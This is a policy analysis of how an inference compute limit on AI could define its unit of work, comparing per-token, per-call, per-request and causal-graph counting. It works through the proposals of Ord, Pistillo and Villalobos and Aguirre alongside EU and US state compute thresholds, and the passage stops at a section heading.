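# What counts as one task under an inference compute limit

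## Why an inference compute limit needs a unit

An inference compute limit would attach a legal duty, or a hard stop, to the amount of computation an AI system uses on one piece of work. Inference means running a trained model. The usual measure of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. No law in force appears to set such a limit. Existing laws with a compute threshold count the computation used to train a model. But the same model can solve harder problems when its operator lets it compute for longer, so some researchers have asked whether a threshold could also cover use.

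Whoever drafts an inference compute limit has to choose a unit, which is the piece of work over which someone adds up the compute before comparing the total with the limit. The unit could be a single submission of text to the model, a user's request together with everything it sets off, a session, or the whole run of an agent (a model placed in a loop that lets it act through tools and decide its next step). The broadest option is all the computation that led to an output.

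### How a language model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. When a user submits a question, the model first processes the question and any documents and earlier conversation that come with it. The hardware can process these tokens in parallel because they all exist already. Writing is slower because the model runs once for each new token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes in a row. However, reading a token takes roughly as many floating-point operations (FLOP) as writing one. Many recent models also write reasoning before they answer, which the user sees in summary or not at all, and these hidden tokens take as much compute as visible ones.

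The compute needed to process a token depends on the size of the model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the hardware multiplies each active parameter (one used for that token) by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. If N is 100 billion, that is about 200 billion FLOP, written 2e11. This estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text grows, so the estimate is too low for very long inputs.

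The word "active" matters because many models use only part of the network for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion of them on any one token (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*), so it uses about 1e10 FLOP per token. Putting the total parameter count into the formula instead would give 2.3e11 FLOP, about 23 times too much.

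A short exchange in which the 100-billion-parameter model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 takes 3e14 FLOP. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the same exchange takes 2.3e15 FLOP, nearly eight times as much, though the visible answer may not be any longer. A job that uses 150,000 tokens takes 3e16 FLOP.

Training takes more compute per token than inference, about 6N FLOP, because the hardware must also work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. A training run of 1e25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, would train this model on about 17 trillion tokens. In inference, the model would have to read and write 50 trillion tokens to use the same compute. A limit on a single piece of work would therefore have to be many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the thresholds now in statute.

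### Why inference came to matter

Training thresholds rely on the fact that, for some years, models trained with more compute were fairly predictably more capable. A regulator could set a threshold at a large amount of training compute and cover the few models at the frontier. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a chart showing that the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose both with more training compute and with more compute used to answer each question. Using more compute to answer a question improves the score without adding to the model's training compute.

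Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew the consequence in February 2025. Suppose, wrote Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that a developer trains a model with 1e24 FLOP, well under every threshold then in use, and multiplies its inference compute by 10,000. It might then perform like a model trained with 1e27. The figure comes from a rule of thumb in the same essay:

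effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Here that is 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. Ord thought this threatened "to break this entire approach". He expected the problem to appear first when a very large multiplier, perhaps 100,000, was used for a few important tasks, since hardly anyone could afford it for every task.

In February, Ord argued against the obvious fix of counting inference compute toward the thresholds too. Existing thresholds identify dangerous models, but one that included inference would depend on how someone was using the model. He called that a different and more challenging kind of rule.

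Ord softened his case eight months later. In the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he writes that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, whereas in February he had argued that it broke them. He keeps the example of the 1e24 model but adds that heavily trained models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still have a great deal of compute behind them. In his discussion of thresholds, he replaces the passage on objects and uses with proposals that regulators test models with large inference budgets or rely more on measured capabilities. He also keeps his February idea of a second, lower training threshold for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference.

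Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a direct reply in August 2026, writing in a personal capacity. The team has a stake in the question because it has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP, and Ord's example is a model trained with exactly that much. Ruiloba Portilla gathered public test results and plotted scores against the number of tokens each model wrote. Returns diminished in every period, and past some point more tokens stopped raising scores. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget.

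The reply and Ord disagree less than they seem to about how much inference compute can replace training compute. In the reply, saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. Each order of magnitude of inference therefore replaces about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, which matches Ord's rule of thumb. The token counts behind the reply's figure give a slightly better rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. At either rate, 10,000 times the inference would make a 1e24 model perform like a model of around 1e27. The main disagreement is over whether inference can be scaled that far before the curve flattens, and the reply's evidence suggests that for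 any one model it usually can't.

Ruiloba Portilla says the analysis covers single runs of a test and leaves out repeated sampling, where a model makes many attempts and a filter keeps the best. That evidence is therefore missing just where a per-task limit would apply. The token budget at which scores peak has also tended to grow over time. And the finding that better-trained models stay ahead doesn't fully answer Ord. If a legislature chose a threshold of 1e26 because it feared what models above it could do, a smaller model that becomes equally capable still falls below the threshold, however far frontier models have advanced by then.

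Ord and Ruiloba Portilla also discuss inference during training, where a developer runs a model at length to produce data for training its successor. Ruiloba Portilla finds this route harder to dismiss. It matters less for a per-task limit because Ord reads the EU threshold as already counting this computation in the training total.

### What the laws count

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to carry systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The Biden administration's executive order set a reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP until it was revoked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed these two rules and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice and marked all three "silent" on inference; none of them attaches a duty to it.

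Ansari's table leaves out the American states, where most of the recent legislating has happened, but their statutes fit the same description. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations. This includes operations from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, as does the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that passed its first chamber. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the enacted Illinois law materially identical to those in the other two. The New York and Illinois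 laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An earlier version of New York's law had a compute threshold, a test based on the dollar cost of training, and another for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments kept only the compute threshold. Later use of a model cannot push it over that threshold, but Cooley adds that later training now can, even if the original run did not.

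Parts of these laws do address how models are used. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from running their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of those assessments, by default every three months. But whether a developer has this duty depends on how much compute went into training a model and whether its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. How long it then runs the model doesn't affect its status. Similarly, Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, so "silent" is a little too strong for the European regime as a whole. Inference affects how a developer assesses a covered model, but it isn't part of the compute test for which models the law covers.

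The EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it is unclear whether that power extends to counting a new kind of computation, such as inference. The reported debate has been about the number. France and Germany wanted it raised, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to any update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 neither suspended nor deferred the duties on general-purpose models. No EU proposal to count inference appears to have surfaced by early October 2026.

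### One piece of work and all the work together

A provider's total inference compute and the compute behind any one result can change independently. Ord gives the example of a fixed stock of chips, which can serve only 1% as many tasks if each task takes 100 times more inference.

Suppose a provider runs the model from the earlier example on chips that deliver 3e22 FLOP a day. The provider can serve 100 million short exchanges at 3e14 FLOP each, or one million long jobs at 3e16 FLOP each. Both workloads use the same total compute, so a cap on the daily total would treat them the same. Under a per-task limit of 2e16 FLOP, which is 100,000 tokens on this model, every long job would exceed the limit and none of the short exchanges would.

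Total inference compute gives some indication of how much work AI can do across an economy. Ord's concern about thresholds is that somebody could concentrate a huge amount of inference on a few tasks that matter. His example is a thief with stolen model weights who wants help towards a chemical or biological weapon and has no need to serve millions of customers. That person's compute would be too small to notice in a provider's daily total, so only a count for each piece of work could identify it. Pistillo and Villalobos have proposed a threshold of this sort, counted per request.

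### Three tests for a unit

A unit should give the same work the same count. In a single model call, the job of 150,000 tokens uses 3e16 FLOP and exceeds the limit of 2e16 FLOP. If a program splits the job into three calls of 50,000 tokens, each uses 1e16 FLOP, so none exceeds a limit counted per call, though the user gets the same result. A unit that fails this test gives people a reason to restructure their software to lower the count.

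How well someone can count usage depends on the unit and on who is counting. A provider can log every token it serves, but a customer may not see the hidden reasoning. An outsider usually doesn't know how many active parameters a closed model has, so can't convert tokens into FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla had to use tokens as a stand-in for compute largely for this reason. California's law sets a related standard for its own definitions, which a state department must review every year from January 2027. According to AGORA's text, the department should aim for definitions that are simple, that parties other than the developer can verify, and that let a developer know before it starts training or deployment whether the law will apply. That last aim is hard to meet for an agent whose run may last ten minutes or three days.

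Under a recital of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk, but inference compute predicts capability unevenly. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two gpt-oss models, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on another test, tau2-bench. Once performance plateaus, extra tokens raise the count without changing the result. Models with very different abilities can also have the same count, since a heavily trained model will usually achieve more with 2e16 FLOP than a lightly trained one.

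## The token, the model call and the request

A request contains model calls, and a model call contains tokens. These are the three smallest units over which a limit could add up compute. At least one published proposal has confused the token with the request, which changes its threshold by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Where each unit starts and stops

Processing a token means running the model over one position in the text. The count includes more than the user typed. In OpenAI's documentation page *Get input token counts*, the sample input "Tell me a joke." comes to 11 tokens, though it has only four words and a full stop. The extra tokens are probably markers that show where a message begins and ends. A model's size largely determines its compute per token, so a compute limit per token would in effect cap active parameters, and the cap would be the same for a one-line answer as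 for a week of work.

A model call starts when software submits text to a model and normally stops when the model produces a marker that ends its answer. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists two reasons a call can stop early with an incomplete response: the model reached the maximum number of output tokens, or a content filter stopped it. The context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, also limits the size of a call. By default, OpenAI rejects an input that is too long for the window.

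The boundary of a call is less clear when the provider also runs tools. OpenAI's interface lets a model search files or run code while it generates a single response, so one call may include several rounds of text generation and tool use. If the calling program ran the tools itself, it would have to submit the results each time, and the same work would count as several calls.

A request starts with one instruction from a user or program and ends when the software returns a result. It may need one model call or thousands. Programmers also use "request" for a single submission to a provider's server, which is a model call in this report's terms. OpenAI's *RequestUsage*, for example, describes a record of usage for "a single API request" (an API is the interface through which programs reach the model). A statute that set a limit "per request" without defining the word could mean either.

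The provider sees every token and every call. The company whose software makes the calls knows which instruction triggered them, but it may see the hidden reasoning only as a count, a summary or an encrypted block. The user sees the instruction and the result. When one company runs both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can count all three units. Otherwise, the provider may receive 300 calls without knowing that they all came from one instruction.

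### A training threshold adjusted for inference

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) try to close several gaps in training thresholds, including the one left by inference. They define "inference compute per request" as the compute used for each user's request, as distinct from a provider's total. Under their proposal, a regulator would work out how much extra training would be equivalent to the extra inference, and would treat the model as having crossed the training threshold if that much extra training would have carried it over. They don't propose a separate limit on inference compute per request.

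The calculation starts from a baseline amount of inference compute for a compute-optimal model, one whose developer divides training compute between model size and data to get the best performance. Pistillo and Villalobos put the baseline at around 1e11 FLOP for a model trained with 1e24 FLOP. The regulator then measures how many orders of magnitude actual inference compute is above the baseline and converts the excess into training compute. For most tasks, they estimate that 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to about 2 of training compute, after which performance usually plateaus. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 5 to 6 are equivalent to 3 to 4.

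In their example, the developer of the 1e24 FLOP model uses 1e15 FLOP for inference instead of 1e11. They count this as three orders of magnitude of extra inference, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of extra training. The regulator would therefore treat the model as if it had taken 1e26 FLOP to train, ten times the European threshold.

### The baseline covers one token

The trouble lies in the figure of 1e11. Developers of compute-optimal models train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, by the usual rule of thumb, and each parameter takes about 6 FLOP per training token. With N parameters, that gives:

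training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For 1e24 FLOP, N is about 9.1e10 parameters. Running this model takes 2N FLOP per token, or about 1.8e11. So the baseline for a whole request is roughly the compute needed for one token.

| Work done by the compute-optimal 1e24 model | Tokens | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above 1e11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1.8e11 | 0.3 |
| Reading "Tell me a joke." | 11 | 2e12 | 1.3 |
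| A short exchange | 1,500 | 2.7e14 | 3.4 |
| The "excess" in the example | 5,500 | 1e15 | 4.0 |

An ordinary long answer, or a short answer to a question about a 5,000-token document, takes 1e15 FLOP, the amount described as excessive in the example. The rule would apply well before that. Reaching the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP from 1e24 takes ten times as much training compute. If the general exchange rate holds for small steps, that corresponds to 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 1e12 to 3e12 FLOP. This model uses that much on 6 to 17 tokens, so it might cross the threshold while processing a short prompt.

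The paragraph that sets the baseline confuses a token with a request. Pistillo and Villalobos note that compute per token is proportional to model size, and conclude that inference compute, which they have just defined per request, grows with the square root of training compute. The figure probably comes from an earlier report for the research group Epoch AI, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which put the compute for "a single inference" close to the square root of training compute. For GPT-3, the report gave 3e23 FLOP for training and 3e11 for an inference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so 3e11 FLOP is about one token, and elsewhere the report counts a query of 1,000 tokens as 1,000 passes through the model. The 2025 paper applies this per-token figure, which was correct, to a whole request.

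The example also contains an arithmetic slip, since 1e15 is four orders of magnitude above 1e11, not three. If Pistillo and Villalobos meant 1e14, the excessive request is only about 550 tokens long. If they meant 1e15, the excess is beyond the range for which they give a general rate, though the plateau they describe would leave the result near 1e26. They write that the regulator should add the excess to the training compute, but adding 1e15 to 1e24 would change the total by one part in a billion. They actually multiply the training compute by 100, and a statute would have to specify multiplication.

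### What a repair would need

Inference can still be converted into training despite these errors, but the conversion needs a different baseline. In the mathematics results that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, ten times the inference means ten times as many complete attempts at a problem, so the baseline should be the compute used for one ordinary answer. For the 1e24 model, a short exchange of 1,500 tokens takes 2.7e14 FLOP. Three orders of magnitude above that is 2.7e17 FLOP, or 1.5 million tokens. Most models' context windows can't hold that much text, so a developer would usually reach the trigger only over many calls. A corrected rule would therefore have to count whole requests rather than single calls.

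Test results suggest that the old baseline also gives too much credit for extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla compared models on GPQA-Diamond using token totals for the whole test, which has 198 questions (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026, *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*). If the models answered each question once, those with more training wrote about 560 tokens per question, and those with less wrote about 8,100 for the same score. Those 8,100 tokens made up for one order of magnitude of training. Generating them with the compute-optimal 1e24 model would use 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute than the 1e11 baseline, and the regulator would count that as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training.

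A repaired baseline would also have to use the model's actual size. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most models depart from the compute-optimal size, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that the gap is widening, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to that size. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9e24 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. A compute-optimal model with that much training would have about 200 billion parameters and use 4e11 FLOP per token. gpt-oss-120b uses only 1e10, so it can process about 40 tokens for the compute that the formula allows for one. Small models with a lot of training would get the most extra tokens, and they also need the least compute to run for a long time.

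The exchange rate between inference and training compute may vary between tasks, which is why Pistillo and Villalobos call their example purely illustrative. A regulator would therefore have to sort requests by subject or pick one rate for all of them. At the rate for mathematics and coding, a model trained with 1e22 FLOP, or even less, could reach the European threshold. They concede that this would be hard to enforce, because hundreds of models exceed 1e23 FLOP and even more exceed 1e22.

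Ord's objection to counting inference applies here too, since the rule would depend on how people use a model. It would be odd if one customer's long request brought a model under regulation. The rule would work better if it referred to the maximum compute the developer allows per request, which the developer can know before release.

### Declaring a reasoning budget for each call

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes close to this. It proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget that anyone can set for one call. Signed interface specifications and auditable logs would support the declaration. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at the maximum budget, so that a customer couldn't get more out of the model than the tests had covered. Caparelli Piochi would write these requirements into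 technical annexes to the EU's code of practice. For models that anyone can download, the developer would disclose the budget in the model's documentation, since no provider controls how people run them.

According to The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, the software enforces such a budget by letting the model write up to a set number of reasoning tokens, then ending the reasoning so that the model has to answer. The newsletter also reports that many strong open models have no reliable budget control of their own.

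However, a reasoning budget covers only part of a call. If the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples reads 200,000 tokens of documents and generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 4e16 FLOP, of which the reasoning accounts for 1%. Any reasoning the model does in its visible answer also falls outside the budget.

The larger problem is that a single agentic task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with extended reasoning, as Caparelli Piochi notes on the same poster. Suppose a provider declares a budget of 32,000 tokens and an agent uses all of it in each of 300 calls. The declared budget corresponds to 6.4e15 FLOP on the same model, but the task takes 1.9e18, so the declaration, though accurate, understates the reasoning behind the result by a factor of 300.

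Caparelli Piochi adds that the combined inference compute can far exceed the compute used for training. That can be true of all the work a model does, but hardly of one task on this scale, since it would take about five million such tasks to match a training run of 1e25 FLOP. Still, the poster's main example fits the concern about long chains. A cybersecurity agent scores below the danger thresholds in isolation, but once it has tools, it repeatedly probes for weak points and tests attacks. The declared budget per call could be the same in both settings.

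### What providers record for each call

A per-call count would need little new infrastructure. Ansari lists per-query accounting as the first of twenty possible mechanisms for governing inference and rates it deployable today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each return a usage record with a call, and Amazon's Bedrock service passes on the records of the models it hosts. The record in OpenAI's *Class ResponseUsage* gives the number of input, output and total tokens, with a breakdown of the output. Providers report the number of hidden reasoning tokens even when they withhold the text, and some separately count input that the model had already processed. Ansari expects that providers could comply soon if a regulator required such records.

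The records are in tokens rather than FLOP, though, and they can't be grouped into requests without more information. OpenAI gives organisations token totals and call counts for fixed periods, but an hour's total may include many users' requests or only part of one. A program can link a call to an earlier response or a stored conversation, but it can also resend the earlier text without a link, and one conversation may contain many requests. OpenAI's software for building agents keeps a usage entry for each call, so the company that runs the agent can add up the entries.

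### Computation inside a call

Some of the computation in a call may never appear in the customer's record. A provider can use a router, a program that sends each message to one of several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. If a router can choose between models with 5 billion and 100 billion active parameters, the same 10,000 tokens may take 1e14 or 2e15 FLOP, but they would count equally toward a token limit.

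Safety checks also add compute. They can be run by separate classifier models, by fixed rules, or by the main model itself. A classifier with 5 billion parameters that reads everything the 100-billion-parameter model reads and writes would add about 5%. If the main model rereads the whole exchange to check it, the compute roughly doubles. According to Ansari, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a moderation service that the customer's program calls before or after the main call. The same kind of check can therefore be part of a call at one company and a separate call at another.

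The extra compute from using a draft model is harder to see. To speed up writing, a provider can have a small "draft" model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in parallel, discarding any it rejects. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and the large model gains three usable tokens from each check. For each check, the large model has to process five positions: the four proposals and the last token already settled. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 1.7e14 FLOP instead of 1e14, before adding the draft model's own compute, and is no better. Ansari considered accounting for draft models as a governance mechanism but dropped the idea because none of the four providers offered such accounting and at most one academic source described it.

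So a FLOP count reflects the difference between a small model and a large one, but it also rises when a provider makes its service faster. A token count misses the difference in model size. Whichever measure the law used, an outsider would have to trust the provider's account of what ran. Secure hardware could help by producing a cryptographic record of the software that handled a call. According to *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), such a record would show "whether the system executed the declared inference stack". Ansari found that none of the four providers offered this through its model interface, and thought adding it would take two to three years.

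### What a per-call limit catches

A per-call limit is workable when a model reasons at length before giving a single answer. With the limit of 2e16 FLOP from the earlier examples, a model of 100 billion parameters exceeds the limit if it reasons for 120,000 tokens before it replies. The provider can count tokens as the model writes them and stop it at the exact token where it reaches the limit, without knowing the user's purpose.

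A per-call limit doesn't restrict long chains of short calls. The agent that makes 300 calls of 32,000 tokens uses 96 times the limit in total without exceeding it in any single call. A program can also easily turn a long call into a chain by sending the unfinished text back whenever a response stops at its maximum length and asking the model to continue. Each new call may have to read the earlier text again, so splitting the work can raise the total compute while lowering the count per call.

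Programs can also get around a per-call limit by using more inference in other ways. In their survey, Hariri et al. (2026) distinguish methods that extend one line of reasoning from methods that combine many finished answers or search among unfinished ones, and warn against treating them all as one interchangeable "budget". A per-call limit reliably restricts only the first kind, because a program can spread the others over any number of calls.

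The gap matters more as models take on longer work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks in fields including software engineering, medicine and mathematics. They say evaluations are moving towards harder tasks that reward long sequences of tool use and repeated attempts, and that results depend increasingly on how much compute a model gets and how it is allocated. A count per request could include that work, but when the provider doesn't control the software making the calls, only the company running that software can be sure which calls belong to the same request.

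## Counting everything that led to an output

Counting per request fails when nobody can tell which model calls belong together. One alternative is to start from the finished output and count every computation that could have changed it, whoever ran it. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed caps on the computation that goes into a neural network and on the speed at which the network runs. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He revised the essay in March 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*, which gives his definitions in its appendixes.

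### The definitions and the limits

The count covers an output's "compute causal graph", the set of digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed the output. This includes running the model, training it, preparing the training data and producing the input. If some of that data or input came from another AI model, the count continues back through that model's graph too. It stops where a human "has provided a significant change to the input". Doubtful cases count, and an earlier computation with a physical path to the output can be left out only if there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

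Aguirre defines three quantities from this graph:

- Training Compute is the total in the graph of a neural network.
- Output Compute is the total in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is how fast Output Compute changes over a series of outputs. He also describes it as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two.

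His examples show how far back the count goes. For a network trained on human-made data, Training Compute is the figure developers already report. For a fine-tuned model, one that a developer has trained further for some purpose, the count includes the original model's compute, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, it includes the training of the larger model that supplied its data. Trials that someone discards using human judgment don't count, an exception that matters for repeated sampling. For a network running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on.

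Aguirre wants governments to cap the compute behind any output at 1e27 FLOP and the rate of computation at 1e20 FLOP/s, and to require reporting above 1e25 FLOP or 1e18 FLOP/s. He estimates that 1e18 FLOP/s is about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the rate cap is about 100,000 chips. The caps would apply to companies that build or host models, not to their users. Reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually become cryptographically attested totals attached to each output.

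The main text applies the 1e27 limit to all the compute that goes into an output, including inference, while the implementation plan and the table of risk tiers in the appendices apply it to training alone. For most outputs, the choice would make almost no difference.

### Training swamps everything else

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples was trained with 1e25 FLOP. A short exchange adds 3e14 FLOP to that, and a long job adds 3e16. The long job uses 100 times as much inference compute, but the two Output Compute totals differ by three parts in a billion. A single output would need about 5 quadrillion tokens to reach 1e27 FLOP, and a cluster running at the maximum permitted rate would take 115 days to process them.

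So Output Compute works as a cap on training, even though it includes inference. It also barely changes in the case that worried Ord, a 10,000-fold increase in inference on a model trained with 1e24 FLOP. If a short exchange on that model takes 2.7e14 FLOP, the increase brings it to 2.7e18 and raises Output Compute by about three parts in a million. Adding training and inference compute treats a FLOP of each as worth the same, but Ord's argument depends on a FLOP of inference being worth far more when it is concentrated on one task.

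Aguirre also wants companies to estimate and report the marginal energy use and financial cost of each output, meaning the extra energy and money needed to produce it. Those figures leave out training, so they would show the hundredfold difference between the short exchange and the long job. A per-task limit could use them, though he sets no limit on them.

A causal graph is a set, so each computation counts once. If an agent calls the same model 300 times, that model's training is counted only once, but if an output depends on two separately trained models, the training of both counts. If each took 6e26 FLOP, each would be legal alone, but even a one-line answer that drew on both would count as 1.2e27 FLOP and exceed the cap. This conflicts somewhat with the rest of the essay, which recommends building systems from several components that people can monitor rather than one opaque model,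 because under the definition every large component adds to the system's total.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses a different total, which would cover all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies could track when inference passes some threshold above the compute used in training. Because this total includes every customer's use, the provider from the earlier example, with chips that deliver 3e22 FLOP a day, would use as much compute on inference as on training after 11 months, even if every customer asked only short questions. Output Compute at least leaves out other customers' requests when they had no influence on the result.

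### Where a human interrupts the count

The count needs a cut-off because people read AI-written text and then type questions influenced by it. Without one, the graph of almost any output would run back through the user's reading to most large models. However, the phrase "significant change" can be interpreted in ways that give very different results.

An agent might work in three stages, each taking 1e18 FLOP, and ask its user to approve the plan before each new stage. Suppose the user just types "yes" each time. The reply adds almost no text, so a rule that judges user input by how much text it adds would count all 3e18 FLOP toward the final output. But the reply also decides whether the next stage runs, so a lenient regulator who judges input by its effect might count only the last 1e18. Developers could then lower their software's count by making it ask for approval more often, whether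 or not the user reads anything.

A stricter reading would close most of that gap by having human input interrupt only the path through whatever the human changed. After the user types "yes", the agent's files and earlier messages remain and still affect what it does next, so the earlier stages would stay in the graph. Aguirre's wording allows this reading but doesn't require it.

Edited drafts are harder to count. If a model writes a 2,000-word report and the user rewrites a third of it before giving it to a second model, most people would call the change significant. But the other two-thirds still depend on the first model's computation, so it is unclear whether to exclude that computation entirely or only for the rewritten third. It is also difficult to decide how much rewriting is significant, since a user can change every sentence without altering the argument, or reverse a conclusion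 by adding "not".

A user who pastes a document into a prompt may add 5,000 tokens to the input without having written any of them. If another company's model wrote the document, that model's training belongs in the graph, but if the user wrote it, the count stops with the user. The provider receives the same text either way and usually can't tell who wrote it.

Under a limit on inference for each task, all three cases could decide whether work is legal. They matter much less under a cap of 1e27 FLOP, because a few stages of inference add very little compared with training. Under that cap, the cut-off has its largest effect on synthetic training data. A student model trained with 2e26 FLOP on text from a teacher trained with 9e26 FLOP has a Training Compute of at least 1.1e27 FLOP, and would be illegal. If human editors revised the teacher's text enough to count as a significant change, the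 student's total could fall to about 2e26 FLOP. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to hire editors and to describe their changes as significant.

### Counting whatever might have mattered

It makes sense to presume that computations count and to have the developer justify leaving any out, because a developer knows far more than a regulator about what influenced an output. But modern software has many possible paths of influence that nobody uses.

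Suppose 1,000 agents each use 1e18 FLOP and save a note in a shared store. The output of an agent that consults the store at the end could depend on all 1e21 FLOP. Even if a log shows that the agent opened only three notes, the other 997 may have affected which three it opened, because a search program may have ranked all the notes and changing any of them could have changed the ranking. A cautious developer would count the compute behind all 1,000 notes, or build the store so that the agents couldn't affect one another.

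The same problem arises with web pages from outside the company. When an agent reads a page that an AI model wrote, the graph includes the compute used to write the page and to train that model, unless a human changed the text significantly before publishing it. Four pages from four unrelated models, each trained with 3e26 FLOP, would add 1.2e27 FLOP. Under a literal interpretation, an agent could exceed the cap by reading them. The graph also includes computation unrelated to AI, such as the simulation behind a weather forecast, which may take more compute than the agent's whole task.

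The attested totals would help in principle, since each page could be labeled with its own total. But anyone could copy the text without the label, and readers couldn't just add the totals together. Two pages from the same 1e25 model would each have a total of about 1e25, and their combined total would also be about 1e25, because the training counts only once. A label would have to identify the models and data behind the page so that a reader's software could remove the overlap.

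Training data raises the same problem on a larger scale. The simplest of Aguirre's examples assumes a network trained on human-created data. A developer who collects text from today's web will also collect text written by earlier models, often without knowing which models or how much. Taken literally, the definition of Training Compute then adds those models' compute to the new model's total. A regulator would probably need to let developers ignore small or unidentifiable contributions, which would weaken the presumption where it is hardest to apply.

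### Measuring the rate

The rate avoids the problem of training swamping inference. Suppose T is a model's Training Compute, a first output uses a further amount A, and a second output builds on the first and uses a further amount B. Then:

rate = [(T + A + B) − (T + A)] ÷ time between outputs = B ÷ time between outputs

Subtracting the Output Compute of one output from that of the next cancels training and the earlier inference only if the second output builds on the first and uses the same models. If one customer's answer takes 2.3e15 FLOP and the next customer's unrelated answer takes 3e14, the difference in Output Compute is negative. If the second output also uses another model trained with 1e25 FLOP, all of that training is included in the difference. With ten seconds between the outputs, the rate would be 1e24 FLOP/s, 10,000 times the cap.

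Aguirre's other wording, the compute used to produce the next output, gives sensible results in both cases, provided it covers only new computation. A law should use that wording and leave out the subtraction. It would also need to specify when timing starts. An agent might work for an hour and then save two files a ten-thousandth of a second apart. If producing the second file took 3e16 FLOP, dividing by the time between the files gives 3e20 FLOP/s, although the agent never ran at close to that speed.

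The approximation based on cluster speed causes a larger discrepancy. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second for one user runs at 1e13 FLOP/s. At full efficiency, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could serve 100,000 such users. Each user's series of outputs is far below the reporting threshold, but the cluster as a whole reaches it. A provider with many small customers therefore has to report if the law counts the whole cluster's compute, but almost no provider has to if it counts each series separately.

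Aguirre seems mainly interested in the system as a whole. In the main text, he describes the rate limit as covering connected neural networks and the other software around them, and he warns that many capable systems running fast and in parallel could together be superhuman. He suggests that the limit could begin as a restriction on how many chips can communicate at high bandwidth. But that restriction would apply to each group of connected machines, and one piece of work can use several groups. Two clusters, each running at 6e19 FLOP/s, could contribute to the same output over a slow connection. Each would be below the cap, but their combined rate would be 1.2e20 FLOP/s.

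### How a limit on rate differs from a limit on total

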